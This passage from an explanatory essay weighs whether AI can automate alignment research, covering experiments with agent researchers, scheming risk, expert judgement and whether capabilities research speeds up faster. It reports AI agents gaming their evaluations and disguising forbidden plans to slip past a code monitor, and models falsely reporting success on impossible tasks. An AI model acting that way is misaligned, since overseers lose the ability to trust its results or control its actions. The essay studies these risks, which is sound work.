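| Normal science | By experiments, testable predictions and proofs | Showing that a model trained to write insecure code also misbehaves in other ways |
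| Conceptual research | By thinking and arguing about it | Describing a threat that nobody can test yet, or proposing an overall safety strategy |

Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about the first two kinds. Biologists and physicists often disagree, but they can run another experiment, and over time their fields have made clear progress. He is more worried about conceptual research, which he compares to philosophy and predicting the future. People in those fields have a much weaker record of reaching agreement, so their approval is a less reliable sign that work is good.

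A commenter on Carlsmith's essay objected that normal science is full of conceptual work. The commenter had found two figures for how long the brain takes to reabsorb certain chemical messengers, roughly 1 and 10 milliseconds. Repeating the experiments would only confirm both figures, so someone would have to suspect that one experiment had not measured what the experimenters thought it had to resolve the conflict. Carlsmith replied that his categories depend on how people can check an idea, not on how much thought it takes to have it. He counts Einstein's theory of relativity as normal science, even though it was a huge conceptual advance, because others could test its predictions. Similarly, once someone has suggested that one of the experiments measured the wrong thing, people can probably test the suggestion.

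Carlsmith's plan is to automate the empirical research first and use it to get better at checking the rest. He gives several examples of what large numbers of automated researchers could do:

- They could test methods of scalable oversight, in which AI helps people judge work that they could not judge well alone. For example, one AI argues for the true answer to a question and another for a false one, and researchers see whether a judge who doesn't know the answer picks the right side.
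- They could keep recent results in string theory out of an AI's training data, then see whether physicists from other specialties can use that AI to reach the same results.
- They could plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and find out which methods help people notice them.
- They could train an AI on easy problems and see how well its good performance carries over to harder ones that people can still mark. This would give some idea of how it behaves on problems that nobody can mark.

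In the last example, people judge the researcher as well as the research, as they already do when they trust a physics textbook partly because they trust the professors who wrote it. If they had good evidence that an AI was honestly trying to do good work, they would not need to find every flaw in its output themselves.

The plan works only if people can build the first automated researchers without major conceptual breakthroughs. Carlsmith is "cautiously optimistic" that they can, though he expects a safe superintelligence to need a good deal of conceptual work. He also concedes that even for the first automated researchers, somebody will have to combine many kinds of evidence into an accurate judgement of the risk, which is partly a conceptual task.

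### Letting a number be the judge

The most thorough test of automated number-go-up research so far comes from Anthropic. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents try to fix ten known failures in small, openly available models:

- giving in to a user's mistaken belief (sycophancy);
- obeying harmful requests disguised by a trick (a jailbreak);
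- following instructions hidden in the material a model is processing;
- seeking power it doesn't need;
- stating things it privately knows to be false;
- making claims that its source doesn't support;
- treating people differently because of their demographic group;
- revealing private information;
- exploiting a measure of success instead of doing what the user wants;
- answering confidently when it doesn't know.

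For each failure, a group of agents first surveyed the published research. Five more agents, all running Claude Opus 4.8, then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. In each round, an agent read the survey and the other agents' results, chose a training method, and described it in a short paper before seeing how well it worked. After a monitor approved the code, the agent trained the model for about 30 minutes on a single chip and sent it to a separate evaluator. It then shared its score with the other agents and started another round.

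A method's score was the share of the possible improvement it achieved. For example, a method that raised a model's test result from 60% to 70% closed a quarter of the gap to a perfect score. Each failure had three to five tests, and the evaluator combined the results with a geometric mean, so a method scored zero overall if there was even one test on which it brought no improvement. The agents never saw the test questions and were not allowed to copy the behaviour of a stronger model. The evaluator also rejected any method that clearly made the model worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

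The agents made progress on all ten failures. For each one, their top-ranked method also improved the model on a test they had not been working towards. The methods still helped on models up to 4.7 times as large, and they reduced nearly all the failures in Petri, an automated multi-turn audit. But the improvement was sometimes modest. In two comparisons on sycophancy, the complete system closed only 23% and 29% of the gap.

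Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 human researchers, covering seven of the ten failures. The researchers averaged two and a half years' experience in AI safety, and each had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The team implemented the ideas and tested them in the same way. On all seven failures, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to get ahead. On three of the seven, no human idea both improved the model and passed the check on its general abilities.

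Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this was not an equal contest. The people had to submit an idea without trying it, whereas the agents could learn from each result. The agents' figure is also the best of about 150 attempts, which makes it too high because the top attempt will usually have been lucky. For example, if 150 methods were equally good and random error typically moved each score by 2 points, the highest score would be about 5 points too high. Human researchers who could run experiments would probably have done much better, and people at the leading AI companies might have had stronger ideas to begin with.

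But the agents' ability to try so many things is useful. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the human researchers were paid $150 an hour. Chen and colleagues propose a division of labour in which people choose or build the tests, agents search for promising methods, and people refine what the agents find. Agents that started from a human researcher's idea did no better than agents that chose their own direction. But all the agents had read the same survey of research by people, so this does not show that human ideas were unnecessary.

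The team found that agents cheated in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping to score better by chance. In other attempts, agents imitated the format of a test in their training data, or disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the monitor. None of these attempts produced a method that the team reported as a success, but Chen and colleagues note that their agents were not trying very hard to avoid detection.

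A smaller experiment came closer to Leike's idea of each AI helping to align a slightly better successor. Claude Sonnet 5 had about 60 hours to create training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet had most of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet 5 used about 2,400 examples to raise the model's score on a Petri audit of the ten failures to 65%. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full training, scored 72%. This is impressive for so little data, but Sonnet 5 had spent the whole time trying to raise that score, which covers only the ten failures.

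These experiments show that AI can already do useful alignment research when people have a good way to measure the problem. Chen and colleagues point out that the tests are only stand-ins for how a model behaves in real use, and they did not check whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks. The method also cannot fix a failure that nobody has thought to measure.

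### Research without a score

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on research questions where success couldn't be measured by a single number. They took the central questions of two papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for six days, with $3,000 for running the model and further credits for experiments. A researcher who had co-written the original paper then reviewed the agent's work as if it were a conference submission.

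One question, which is close to alignment research, was about the personas that language models adopt and how well people can control them. The other was about detecting changes in the data fed to a certain type of model. Both would be normal science in Carlsmith's scheme, because researchers could investigate them with experiments.

The agents did nearly all the engineering themselves. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. People had to fix one software bug, and they extended the deadline by a day and asked for clearer writing. But the reviewers rejected both papers, giving the one on personas 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6.

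The agents' main weakness was their judgement. They started with ideas much like those of the original researchers, then dropped them after small, weak experiments. The agent studying personas had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other agent tried a few signals inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal would. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed that paper, called this "a huge leap". Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

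The agents also had access to AI reviewers, which found many of the same problems as the human experts. But the reviews mixed the most serious problems with many small ones, and the agents treated them all as about equally important. They mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, when they needed to start again with better data or a different method. One of the outside AI reviewing tools recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents gave that recommendation too much weight.

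Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the work, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Two members of the team acknowledge in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that they are known for a particular position in the debate about self-improving AI, and that this could affect how they conduct such research. A repeat of one experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced similar failures, which makes it less likely that the result was peculiar to one model or set of tools. But both models are older than GPT-6 Astra, and the findings may not hold for its successors.

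Both studies used Claude Opus 4.8, so their results can be read together. When the agents had a reliable score, they could see when an attempt had failed and try something else. Without one, they had to decide for themselves whether an experiment was convincing or an idea deserved more time, and they decided badly. This suggests that, for now, people can get a lot of help from agents by turning parts of research into measurable problems, but must still make most of the judgements about what to measure and what the results mean.

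Kirgis and colleagues' results are encouraging in one respect, because the human reviewers easily recognised bad work. But each reviewer had spent months on the same question, and the team needed more than a hundred hours to analyse the agents' records. A developer with thousands of automated researchers could not give every paper that much attention.

### How good evidence can add up to a bad conclusion

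The more worrying possibility is that AI will produce research that looks convincing to experts but is wrong. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that this could lead developers to release a dangerous model even if none of the AIs doing the research is trying to deceive them. Its four authors, including Irving, all worked at the UK's AI Security Institute.

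They consider a plan like Leike's, in which each generation of AI helps people study the next. All this research is meant to estimate the chance that the next model is scheming, and the developer releases the model if the estimate is low enough.

Researchers cannot directly test whether a model would do serious harm if it had a real chance, because giving it that chance would be too dangerous. They have to use substitutes, such as honesty tests, model organisms and measurements of the model's internal activity. Someone must then judge how strong this indirect evidence is.

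People often make such judgements badly. In the nineteenth century, most physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible medium called the aether, despite a lack of evidence for it. They gave up the idea after an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's work in 1905. Science can recover from mistakes like this because people keep testing their ideas, and being wrong for a few decades is rarely disastrous. But if developers are wrong about whether a powerful AI is safe, they may release it before anyone discovers the mistake.

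Human alignment researchers have this problem too. Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons why it could be worse when AI does the research:

- Developers train AI to produce work that people approve of. This removes the mistakes that people notice and leaves the ones they miss. Greenblatt told Transformer that such training also discourages models from pointing out problems in their own work, because they would lose reward for it.
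- AI can make mistakes that no person would think to look for. An agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", for instance, and so reveal to the model under study that it is being tested.
- AI can produce far more research than people have time to review carefully.
- Some solutions may depend on ideas that people cannot understand at all.
- Copies of one model, or models with similar training, are likely to share the same mistakes.

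The last problem could mislead people even if every study were sound. Suppose ten studies all find no sign that a model is scheming, but all rely on the same theory of how models come to behave as they do. If that theory is wrong, all ten may be uninformative, and their agreement will make people much too confident.

Some invented numbers show how large the effect can be. Suppose people initially think there is a 50% chance that a model is scheming. A study gives a reassuring result 90% of the time if the model is not scheming and 30% of the time if it is. Now suppose there is also a 10% chance that the theory behind the studies is wrong, in which case they give reassuring results 90% of the time whether or not the model is scheming. The table shows the chance that the model is scheming after a run of reassuring results.

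| Reassuring studies | If each study is independent and sound | If all rely on the doubtful theory |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 29% |
| 3 | 3.6% | 12% |
| 10 | 0.002% | 9.1% |
| 100 | Practically zero | 9.1% |

After ten studies, someone who ignored the shared theory would think the risk was about 1 in 59,000, when it was really 1 in 11 (9.1%). Another 90 studies of the same type would hardly change the real risk, but one reassuring study that did not depend on the theory would reduce it to about 3.2%. So a developer would learn much more from a few studies that could fail for different reasons than from a great many similar ones, which automated researchers can produce most easily.

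Human scientists can also follow a shared idea for too long. Transformer gives the example of an influential 2006 paper supporting the theory that a certain protein causes Alzheimer's disease. The paper contained clear evidence of fraud, yet the theory guided the field for nearly 20 years, possibly in the wrong direction. Automated research could go just as far wrong in months.

Some evidence already suggests that AI agents doing research tend to think alike. In the Anthropic experiment, 98% of the methods that agents proposed for sycophancy used the same basic approach, and 95% of those for power seeking did. But the agents could read one another's results, and for some failures they switched to a different approach when it worked better. Agents that choose the same method may also make different mistakes.

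The evidence that AI makes errors people can't detect is weaker. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests in which current models were given impossible programming tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success 29% of the time. These tests show that models sometimes present bad work as good, but researchers caught them doing it. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues studied were fairly honest about their weak results and made familiar human kinds of errors. The argument is therefore mainly a warning about future systems, whose work will be harder to follow. It assumes that those systems will be trying to help, and an AI that deliberately withheld its best efforts would make the problem worse.

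Bowkis and colleagues see two main ways to prepare, and neither is ready. Developers could train AI on problems that people can mark and hope that its good judgement carries over to problems they can't, but they would have to mark those harder problems to know whether it had. Alternatively, they could use scalable oversight to break a hard judgement into easier ones. Some of the easier judgements would still be matters of opinion, though, and there is no existing method for combining them when they all depend on the same assumptions.

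This is a serious difficulty for Carlsmith's plan because it arises in the overall judgement of risk, the task he admits is conceptual. Automated experiments could produce a great deal of evidence without making that judgement much better. The plan could still succeed if the experiments also taught people how to combine evidence. For example, Bowkis and colleagues suggest having one group use AI to hide errors in a large collection of papers while another group uses AI to look for them. That would test a conceptual skill empirically, much like the planted mistakes Carlsmith proposes.

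### Can people buy work that they can't judge?

The alignment researcher John Wentworth thinks the main obstacle is the people giving the instructions. *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (johnswentworth, 2023) starts with a comic video in which a client asks an expert to draw seven red lines, all perpendicular to one another, some of them in green or transparent ink. The expert tries to explain that nobody can do this, but the client hears only that it is possible in principle. Wentworth thinks people who ask AI to solve alignment will be in the client's position, because they don't understand the problem well enough to know what to ask for or whether their request makes sense.

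Wentworth gives the example of someone who asks an early language model whether people will be happy with the results of a plan it has just proposed. The model produces whatever text would likely follow such a question on the internet. A colleague examines its inner workings and correctly reports that it is not trying to deceive anyone, so their manager trusts the answer. The manager overlooks the possibility that the answer has nothing to do with whether the plan is good. Wentworth expects real mistakes to be less obvious.

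In his view, a more expert AI would not solve the problem, because people need some expertise of their own to recognise an expert. They can't train an AI to reason well about alignment if they can't tell good reasoning from bad. They also can't count on learning from their mistakes, because they have no reason to try again if they don't notice that anything has gone wrong.

This is too strong as a general claim about buying expert work. People often pay successfully for work they couldn't do themselves, and many can tell whether a bridge stands up or a program runs without knowing how to build either. A reviewer of Wentworth's essay similarly argues that an idea is usually easier to understand than to invent. The reviewer adds that otherwise even someone who had solved alignment would be unable to convince anyone else, which doesn't seem true.

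But some claims are much harder to check than others. In the discussion under Carlsmith's essay, a commenter imagined asking an AI whether a research paper is missing any important ideas. If the AI names one, an expert can usually tell whether it is right, but there is no easy way to confirm an answer that nothing is missing. A developer deciding whether to release a model needs this harder kind of answer, because it wants to know that nobody has overlooked a serious danger.

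Carlsmith replied that people face this problem whenever they ask AI for ideas, including ideas for making AI more capable, so businesses will have good reasons to work on it. This is somewhat reassuring, but Carlsmith grants that mistakes about safety could do far more harm than mistakes in making AI more capable.

The 2026 experiments support part of Wentworth's argument. Kirgis and colleagues had the agents' two papers reviewed by unusually expert clients, who rejected both. A client who knew little about the subject and relied on the most lenient AI reviewer might well have accepted an early draft. In the Anthropic experiment, people could judge the results without understanding every method, but only because other experts had already spent years working out how to measure the ten failures.

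Success with measurable problems may also make developers too trusting. *Preparing for Automated Alignment* describes how handing research over to AIs might seem to go well at first, leaving people complacent and with little margin for error if the research suddenly fails. Good results on the ten failures would be poor evidence that the same agents could be trusted to judge whether a new model was scheming.

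Wentworth advises people to learn more about alignment themselves, particularly about the problems that will arise with AI much smarter than they are. He doubts that anyone will fully understand these problems in time, but thinks that even partial knowledge would help people ask better questions and notice bad answers. Supporters of automated research can accept this advice too. The reviewer who disagreed with Wentworth thought that people might get useful work from AI if they moved one step at a time, thought about each proposal at length, and had strong protection against deception, which nobody yet knows how to build. A developer could work that slowly only if it had enough time before D and was willing to let its competitors move ahead.

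## Does automation speed up capabilities research more than alignment research?

Even good alignment research helps only if people finish enough of it before D, and the AI that speeds it up can also bring D closer. Carlsmith's *AI for AI safety* describes two feedback loops that AI contributes to. In the capabilities loop, AI helps developers build better AI, which helps them build the next model sooner. In the safety loop, AI helps people predict what a model will do, correct it and confine it, so that they can safely use a stronger model for more of the same work. The bet depends on the safety loop keeping up with the capabilities loop.

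Suppose, using invented numbers, that D would be 60 months away without AI's help, so alignment researchers could do 60 months of work first. If AI makes both kinds of research five times faster, D arrives after 12 months, but alignment researchers still do 60 months' worth of work. If AI makes capabilities research five times faster and alignment research only twice as fast, they do 24 months' worth. So a fast capabilities loop reduces the alignment research done before D only if alignment research speeds up less than capabilities research. Either way, it leaves less time for anything AI can't speed up, such as passing laws.

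### Why capabilities research may gain more

Developers can usually measure whether they have made a model more capable, so an agent can try a hundred training methods and keep the one with the best test score. Anthropic's automated researchers did the same for ten alignment failures, but only because people had already worked out how to measure those failures. Nobody has a comparable score for whether a model is scheming.

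Capabilities research also brings in revenue sooner, since a better model can make money within months and a better understanding of scheming may never make any. AI companies have generally given capabilities research more people and chips than alignment research, and OpenAI's Superalignment team complained that it never got the computing power it had been promised.

Agents may also be less useful for safety work than for capabilities work. GPT-6 Astra did worse on coding tasks that OpenAI labeled safety research than on matched tasks labeled capabilities research. If the same gap appears in real work, agents would help a capabilities team more than a safety team, even when the two teams' tasks are equally hard.

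### The work that people still have to do

Amdahl's law, a formula from computer engineering, shows how much the unautomated part of a job limits the overall speedup. Suppose AI does a share f of the work s times faster, and people do the rest at their old speed. If the job used to take one unit of time, the people's part still takes 1 − f and the AI's part now takes f/s, so the whole job goes 1/((1 − f) + f/s) times faster.

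Suppose AI can do 90% of capabilities research and 60% of alignment research, and does that work 20 times faster than humans in both fields. These percentages are hypothetical because nobody has measured the real ones.

| | Capabilities research | Alignment research | Alignment research with twice the people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for the people's part | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Time for the AI's part | 0.045 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
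| Total time | 0.145 | 0.43 | 0.23 |
| Speed-up | 6.9 times | 2.3 times | 4.3 times |

In this example, AI works equally fast in both fields, but capabilities research speeds up three times as much. Alignment research is short of people, so hiring would help it a great deal. Doubling the number of agents instead would cut the time for the AI's part from 0.03 to 0.015 and raise the speed-up only from 2.3 to 2.4. To match capabilities research through hiring alone, alignment research would need about three and a half times as many people as it has now.

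OpenAI has raised the same concern about its own work. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that the company thinks tasks AI can't easily do could hold back progress as they take up more of researchers' time. In the table, the part of capabilities research done by people grows from 10% to 69% of the total time.

The formula is only a rough guide because it assumes a fixed list of tasks. As Leike suggested, researchers can sometimes replace a task that needs judgement with a lot of cheap AI labour, which would raise alignment's speed-up above 2.3. On the other hand, the formula assumes that new staff are as good as existing staff, and alignment has few experts to hire, so the speed-up could be lower.

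### Why alignment research may keep up

Limited computing power may slow capabilities research more than alignment research. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents* reports OpenAI's warning that the supply of computing power may increasingly determine how fast experiments can run. If agents propose more experiments than the available chips can run, better agents won't help much. Carlsmith expects many alignment experiments to need less computing power than capabilities research, so alignment teams might reach the limit later.

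The two fields also share many methods. An agent that can write research code, launch experiments and summarise the results is useful in both, so alignment researchers get much of the benefit of tools that companies build for commercial reasons. But alignment research can also advance capabilities. People interested in alignment did much of the early work on reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers and later made chatbots far more useful as products.

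A company can also reassign agents much more easily than people. Training a thousand capabilities researchers in alignment might take years, but the company could move a thousand agents to alignment projects in an afternoon. Amdahl's law limits how much that would achieve. If people are already the bottleneck, as in the example, the extra agents add almost nothing unless the company also moves some of its people.

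### How fast capabilities research is going

The most detailed evidence on the capabilities loop is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff worked at Anthropic for 11 weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free access to Anthropic's models.

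METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

The estimate uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. Epoch AI, a research organisation, created the original index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

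Outsiders could not have seen all of this, because the data include unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three that finished training between July and October. Anthropic's report on Haiku 5.5 had given a figure of 1.7, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* points out that someone who looked only at public models could have argued that there was a single jump with Claude Mythos and no lasting change of pace.

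The result also varies with the method of analysis, from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included, according to Lorica (2026) in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. Bot Mutiny reports METR's view that the drop may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less closely tuned to the tests than its rivals' models are.

METR also warns that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would inflate the estimate because it is the ratio of the recent pace to the earlier one. A hypothetical company that went from 10 points a year to 19 would have sped up 1.9 times, but if its normal pace was 14 points, it would be only about 1.4 times faster than normal. The index also favours tasks with answers that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate progress on other tasks. METR thinks it could equally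 have underestimated the acceleration, since some growth rates have risen again recently and the index has sometimes lagged behind what models can do in practice.

OpenAI's figures suggest a smaller change. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* reports that OpenAI's leading models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on the company's internal version of the same index. That is about 17% faster than Epoch AI's estimate of 14 points a year, which starts in late 2024, though the two figures cover overlapping periods and come from different versions of the index. Over the same months, OpenAI's use of agents grew until, by October, each researcher had agents doing the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour days of work every day. This was 11 times the earlier level, so progress has not yet sped up in proportion to the increase in AI labour.

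Anthropic has tied some of its safety commitments to how much AI speeds up its research. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that the threshold is the point where AI lets the company make two years of progress in one. By then, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens inside its own AI development. In August, the company said it did not believe its models had reached this threshold.

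METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. After reading METR's assessment of October's pace, Cotra, who works at METR, wrote that Anthropic appeared to have passed the threshold it calls "dramatic acceleration". So automated capabilities research can cross a safety threshold before the company agrees that it has.

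### How much of the speed comes from AI

METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, with a lot of uncertainty. If that is right, Anthropic is going 1.9 times its old pace and would be going about 1.2 times that pace without AI's help. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. A hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration in late 2025, but Rodriguez says these can't explain why it has lasted.

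Anthropic's staff told METR that AI mostly assists them and does not yet contribute entirely by itself, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic cofounder who leads much of its safety work, summarised METR's finding in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He wrote that AI alone can't yet make the most important contributions to training a model. If METR's estimate is right, AI can roughly double the pace of capabilities progress long before it takes over the research from people.

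Outsiders cannot properly check the 80% figure, because Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the report and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers speed up. McCandlish accepts that this makes METR's work harder to check, but he thinks publishing the causes would give rivals "a roadmap" and worsen the risks that worry METR. METR says that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than would be ideal, and that neither its own researchers nor Anthropic's are sure how to fit the evidence together. On 5 November, McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks.

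Tadepalli (2026) has since questioned the figure without relying on the redacted evidence. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* argues that AI causes less than half of the acceleration. Researchers need chips to test their ideas, so a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to buy them more chips. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but Tadepalli's argument is about the compute used for experiments.

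He uses a model of Greenblatt's in which the rate of software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Labour includes the work of people and AI. If AI doubles the labour and compute stays the same, progress is about 1.46 times as fast (2^0.55). If the company also doubles its compute for experiments, progress is twice as fast, and AI alone would have produced a little under half of the gain.

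Credit for the speedup can't be divided cleanly between compute and AI, because the two work together. If the company had doubled the compute first, progress would have been 1.37 times as fast, and AI would get credit for the remaining 0.63. Tadepalli's argument also depends on his inference that Anthropic, having an incentive to scale up its compute for experiments, did so.

In this model, an alignment team that gets twice the AI labour but no extra chips would go 1.46 times as fast, while a capabilities team that gets twice as much of both would go twice as fast. The same agents could therefore widen the gap between the teams because the company gave the capabilities team more chips.

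### What researchers say about their own speed

Anthropic's employees report far larger gains than the index shows. In informal polls in October, users of its best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, double the figure for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated this as very weak evidence because people had answered with little effort and one person working faster doesn't speed up a whole company by the same amount. By Amdahl's law, a 12-fold gain on 55% of the work and no gain on the rest would double the overall pace, which is about what METR found.

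People are also bad at judging how much AI helps them. In 2025, METR asked 16 experienced programmers to do real tasks on projects they knew well, and chose at random which tasks they could use AI for. The programmers expected AI to make them 24% faster, according to IBM's *本当にAIでコーディングが速くなりますか?*. The tasks took 19% longer with AI, but afterwards the programmers still believed it had made them 20% faster. They mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which are far weaker than today's models, so the slowdown is out of date, but there is less reason to think that people have become better at judging their own speed.

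In its review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) criticised an earlier survey by the company on similar grounds. It found that the survey gave little evidence about the level of risk because of its sample size and the framing and coarseness of its questions.

Counting code avoids the problem of asking people, but it can overstate productivity. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that the company's typical engineer added eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company says this "is almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

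Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, used standard economic models to estimate what the eightfold increase means for research. He argues that if the new code is as good as the old, every model he tried implies that coding agents alone have more than doubled a researcher's output. Others at METR disagree with him.

Their disagreement depends partly on what researchers do with the extra code. Suppose a researcher used to spend half her time coding, and every finding still needs as much code and thought as before. Even if AI did all the coding instantly, she could at most double her findings, and her code would only double too. If her code increases eightfold, then either she is writing more code for each finding or findings need less thought than this example assumes. One commenter on Kwa's argument described experiencing the first possibility, saying their team could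 now test more product ideas but found good ones about as often as before.

OpenAI asked research staff a better question: what would they give up to keep their coding agents for three months? The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. If a team's output is proportional to its size, a team that would accept a 40% cut thinks AI makes each person about 1.7 times as productive. This is much closer to METR's estimate than to the 12-fold gain in Anthropic's polls, although it comes from a different company.

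The 10 to 25% of staff that Anthropic's alignment managers would have given up in late 2025 implies a gain of only 1.1 to 1.3 times. AI may help alignment less, but the lower figure could also reflect weaker models, since the managers answered most of a year earlier. A company could easily make a fair comparison by asking its alignment and capabilities teams the same question on the same day.

### What there is to measure on the alignment side

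OpenAI reports that the documented workweeks its researchers spent on safety and alignment rose by 77% from January to September 2026. This was the largest absolute increase among its major research areas. The increase came from new hires and researchers who moved from other work, and it sped up after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July.

In the Amdahl example, alignment research needs more human effort above all. If 77% more people worked on the unautomated part and the invented shares stayed the same, the speed-up for alignment research would rise from 2.3 to about 3.9, still well short of the 6.9 for capabilities research.

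However, the 77% measures effort, not progress. Some of the extra weeks may have gone into securing systems after the break-in, which protects people but doesn't help align a stronger model. The figure also doesn't show what share of OpenAI's research goes to safety. Safety work could have the largest increase of any area and still shrink as a share of the total, if many other areas started smaller and grew by almost as much.

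The amount of computing power given to safety is just as hard to interpret. A Ukrainian report, *OpenAI заявила, що її AI-агенти вже виконують у 3,1 раза більше роботи*, cites an OpenAI estimate that monitoring can use about 20% as much computing power as the work it checks. A company could count this as a large contribution to safety, though most of it would go to monitoring current agents and little to research.

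Capabilities, by contrast, already have more than one candidate for a common scale. Besides Epoch AI's index, OpenAI's Pachocki has proposed comparing developers by perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, and has published some of OpenAI's results. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, objects that perplexity covers only the first stage of training and is hard to compare between companies. Measured by perplexity, OpenAI's models barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, although they became far more useful.

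The closest equivalents for alignment are audits such as Anthropic's, which score how often a model misbehaves. They aren't comparable to a capability index, partly because models increasingly recognise tests, so a better score may not mean better behaviour. Each audit also covers one existing model, while alignment research aims to prepare for models that nobody has built, so a company could get a perfect score every year without getting closer to aligning superintelligence.

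A better measure would have to get harder as AI improves. For example, each year one team could plant hidden aims in the strongest model available and train it to conceal them, while another team tried to find them. If the share found stayed steady as models became stronger, alignment research would be keeping up on at least this task. AuditBench is a small version of what this test would need, though the share found would again depend on how the first team planted the aims.

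### How much work the next step takes

Even if AI sped up both fields equally, alignment could fall behind or pull ahead, depending on how much labour each field needs for one further step. For capabilities, a step might be a model that is better by some fixed amount. For alignment, it would be understanding enough to use that model safely.

Suppose a company has 900 people on capabilities and 100 on alignment, and AI makes all of them 10 times as productive. Each year they then do 9,000 researcher-years of capabilities work and 1,000 of alignment work. If the next capabilities step takes 4,500 researcher-years, the company will finish it in six months. Whether alignment is ready by then depends on how much work it needs. The amounts in the table are again invented.

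| Work that the next alignment step needs | Time it takes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 250 researcher-years | 3 months | Ready before the new model |
| 500 researcher-years | 6 months | Ready at the same time |
| 1,000 researcher-years | 12 months | Six months late |

People who expect alignment to be fairly easy, such as Garriga-Alonso, in effect expect something like the first row, because on their view most of what worked on the last model should work on the next. If Irving is right about a phase shift above human level, the amount of alignment work needed could jump at that point.

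The two fields may also differ in how well they turn extra labour into progress. In Greenblatt's model, where the exponent on labour is 0.55, ten times the labour with the same chips makes capabilities research about 3.5 times faster. Greenblatt estimated this exponent for software progress in general, but nobody has estimated one for alignment, so the following values are made up for illustration. If alignment depends less on chips, its exponent might be 0.8, and ten times the labour would make it 6.3 times faster. If it depends mostly on rare insights that more workers can't speed up, the exponent might be 0.2, and it would be only 1.6 times faster. In Lermen's bedrock analogy, extra labour doesn't help at all, which corresponds to an exponent of zero.

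There is a little evidence on each side. METR did not see diminishing returns at Anthropic strong enough to stop capabilities from advancing over the next 12 months, but it has limited confidence in this because its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment. Anthropic's automated alignment researchers made progress on all ten of the failures they worked on, but people could already measure those failures, so they are probably easier to automate work on than any problems that would hold alignment research back.

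OpenAI may already have the data for a better answer. Its safety and alignment effort rose by more than three-quarters in eight months while its agents were improving, and the company knows which projects the extra weeks of work went into and what they produced. By comparing these results with those of the capabilities teams that grew more slowly, it could begin to estimate the value of an additional week of work in each field.

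## How long would the window last?

Most published estimates are for the length of takeoff, the time from automated AI research to superintelligence. Hardly anyone has tried to estimate the length of the window. The two periods overlap but start and end at different points.

The window starts earlier. U may have passed in 2025, whereas no company is known to have fully automated its research as of November 2026. It may also end earlier, because an AI could become able to take power while still well short of superintelligence.

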